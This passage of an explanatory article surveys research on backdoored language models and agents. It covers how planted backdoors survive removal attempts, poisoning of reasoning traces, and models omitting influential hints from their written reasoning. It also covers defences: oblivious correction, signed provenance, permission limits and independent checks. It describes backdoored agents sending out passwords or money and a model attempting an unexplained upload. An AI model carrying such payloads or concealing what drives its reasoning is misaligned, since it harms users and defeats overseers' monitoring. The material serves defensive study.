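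The researchers then trained 40 of the models to ignore the defender's trigger. In 35 of them, the original attack then succeeded less than 5% of the time. This may overstate how well the method works, because relatively few of the 40 had a backdoor that had fully survived the first step. Training the model to complete the user's task worked in 21 of 22 cases. Training it to say that it had noticed the trigger and then decline the harmful action worked in 14 of 18.

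An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When the researchers planted another backdoor in models that already had two to four, it erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%). Even when they assumed the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained the model to ignore it, eight of the 60 other backdoors survived, and in one case a money-transfer backdoor still worked every time.

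The examples used to plant a backdoor also affected how long it lasted. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived and planted them again with examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but four of the five disappeared when the researchers planted the second backdoor. An attacker could test several versions and publish the most durable one.

Huang and colleagues found that the original backdoor never fully survived when its trigger and the second backdoor's trigger were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages. Their models output a phrase announcing the trigger when one was present, and this phrase was the same for all triggers of one type. They think the shared phrase helped the second backdoor take over the first. A real attacker would have no reason to include an announcement, so the pattern may not hold for real backdoors.

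The study covers one model and one test environment, and a real defender would not know which row of the table applied. The researchers still found traces of the original trigger in one repaired model's internal activity, although the model now behaved normally. They also cite earlier evidence that ordinary safety training can leave a planted behaviour in place.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before answering, which might let them recover from a backdoor. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tested this on a Qwen model trained to reason through problems. They poisoned only the reasoning in the training examples and left the questions and correct final answers unchanged. The backdoor was meant to make the model switch to solving a different problem partway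 through.

With 280 poisoned samples, the switch appeared in about 64% of the reasoning but only 14% of the final answers. Sometimes the model detected the inconsistency and returned to the original problem. In other cases, its answer did not follow from its reasoning.

This is only limited evidence that reasoning protects against backdoors. The poisoned examples had correct final answers, so training may have taught the model to answer correctly after faulty reasoning. An attacker can also poison the answers or actions. The *Sleeper Cell* agent was also built on a reasoning model, and its backdoor worked almost every time.

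A defender also cannot rely on reading the model's reasoning. In tests cited by Foerster and colleagues, researchers put problematic hints in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hints out of its written reasoning 59% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 81%, even when the hints influenced the model. *Critical-CoT* (2026) proposes training models on examples of reasoning that recognises and rejects a backdoor, but warns that poisoned reasoning can be coherent and human-like, which makes it harder to detect.

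### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove even a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds or subtracts numbers and keeps only the last three digits. It is right 85% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, but an attacker has made it get 200 + 300 wrong. Instead of asking for that sum, the user picks a random number, say 470, and asks for 200 + 470, which is 670, and for 300 − 470, which wraps around to 830. The user then asks for 670 + 830 and gets 500, the correct answer.

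All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process 101 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, it is right about 99% of the time.

A similar trick works on a model f if the correct output is a weighted sum of the input's features. In its simplest form, the defender calculates the output for a suspicious input x* as

f(x*) = f(x* + r) − f(r)

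where r is random. The full method chooses its questions so that each one looks like an ordinary input. If the attacker had corrupted the answers to many ordinary inputs, the model's overall accuracy would have dropped, so most of the answers must be close to correct.

This differs from a common defence against evasion attacks, which adds a little noise to x* and takes a vote among the model's answers. That defence can fail against a backdoor because an attacker can corrupt the answers to every input near x* without affecting overall accuracy.

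The method doesn't need the weights, but it requires the true relationship between inputs and outputs to be close to a weighted sum, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function. Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and yes-or-no functions that depend on only a few inputs. The researchers prove that the repaired output will be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, and that it will be accurate on average, but they don't guarantee a correct answer for every input.

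It isn't clear how to apply this method to photographs or text. For example, nobody knows how to turn "Is this a stop sign?" into questions about random images whose answers can be combined into the original answer. Asking a large model many questions for each input would also take much more computation. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

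### What a signature proves

A company that can't be sure it has removed every backdoor can still find out where the model came from. A publisher can sign the file's hash with a secret key, and the signature check will then fail if even one weight is later changed.

Signing takes little effort and protects well against altered copies of a known model. But like the signed list in the BadEngram study, it does nothing about a backdoor that was in the model before it was signed, and it doesn't prove that the right person held the key.

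The signature also stops applying when someone fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model, because the result is a different file. A provenance record can fill this gap. Each person who changes the model would sign a record listing the hashes of the files they started with, the data and software they used, and the hash of the result. The next user would know which files to use when repeating a merge or compression. If someone later discovered a poisoned dataset, companies could find the models trained on it.

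Such a record is reliable only if the person who writes it is honest. An attacker can sign a true account of the base model and leave out the poisoned examples. Repeating a training run to check the account is expensive and may not give identical weights. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, point out that most developers of Chinese open-weight models don't disclose the training data at all.

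### Limiting what the model can do

In guidance published in October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA assume that checks before deployment will miss some problems. According to Help Net Security, they recommend controls that an organisation can update quickly, because retraining a model may take too long when a new threat appears. These controls include input and output filtering, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. The companies also advise monitoring the repositories that distribute the model for changes.

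Restricting a model's access limits what the payload can do even when nobody knows the trigger, whereas filtering works best when somebody knows what to look for. The *Sleeper Cell* agent could not have sent out passwords if it had run on a computer with no passwords and no connection to the attacker's server. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file, Cohere's test environment blocked the upload, even though nobody knew why the model had tried it.

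An agent that only answers questions about a calendar doesn't need permission to delete files. If a bank requires approval for transfers over $500, a backdoored agent can't move $5,000 at once on its own, and a limit on the number of transfers would stop it from sending the money in ten smaller payments.

These limits also make an agent less useful. A programming assistant often needs permission to download software and run commands, and ProjectDiscovery's backdoor used the same permissions. The agent can keep them if a person approves each risky action, but this takes time, and someone who approves hundreds of similar commands a day may miss the malicious one. The agents in Huang and colleagues' study had instructions to complete tasks without asking for confirmation, so the results don't show how many attacks a person would have stopped. The researchers say they also have yet to test other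 defences, including software that screens the data an agent receives from its tools.

Limiting a model's permissions doesn't help when the harm is in the output the model is supposed to produce. A backdoored programming assistant can still write insecure code, and a backdoored malware filter can still label malware harmless.

### Independent checks beside a classifier

A company can add a second check to a classifier. In the invented malware filter, 940 of 1,000 marked malicious files got through. If a second filter missed 2% of malware and its mistakes were unrelated to the mark, only about 19 of those 940 would pass both.

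The second filter has to be independent of the first. If both suppliers trained on the same public feed, both filters may have learned the same mark. If a mark also fools clean classifiers, as one of the malware marks did, a file carrying it could pass both filters even if only one had a backdoor. Blocking every file that either filter flagged would also cause more false alarms. If each filter wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless files, the company could block up to 22,000 of every million harmless files.

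Fixed rules are a more independent check because an attacker can't poison them through the training data. Corallo and colleagues studied such rules. The word "reasoning" in their paper's title refers to these rules, not to a language model's written reasoning. In one task, the system had to add a known number to a handwritten digit, and the attacker wanted the total to be 9 whenever the image contained a BadNets patch. The attack worked 99.8% of the time on a network that learned to give the total directly, but only 9.8% of the time when the network read the digit and a fixed program did the addition.

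The trigger can make the network read every marked image as the same digit, for example 4. The total is then 9 only if the known number happens to be 5, which is true about one time in ten. More generally, if z is the digit that the trigger forces and c is the known number, the attack can succeed at most

max_z Pr[rule(z, c) = y_t]

of the time, where y_t is the attacker's target. When the program multiplied instead, a target of 0 succeeded 99.9% of the time, because 0 times anything is 0. A target of 13 never succeeded, because no two digits multiply to 13. The rules also gave little protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer.

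Rules like these take little compute, but they only work where people can state in advance which answers are possible. A malware filter has two possible answers, malicious or benign, and both are plausible for almost any file.
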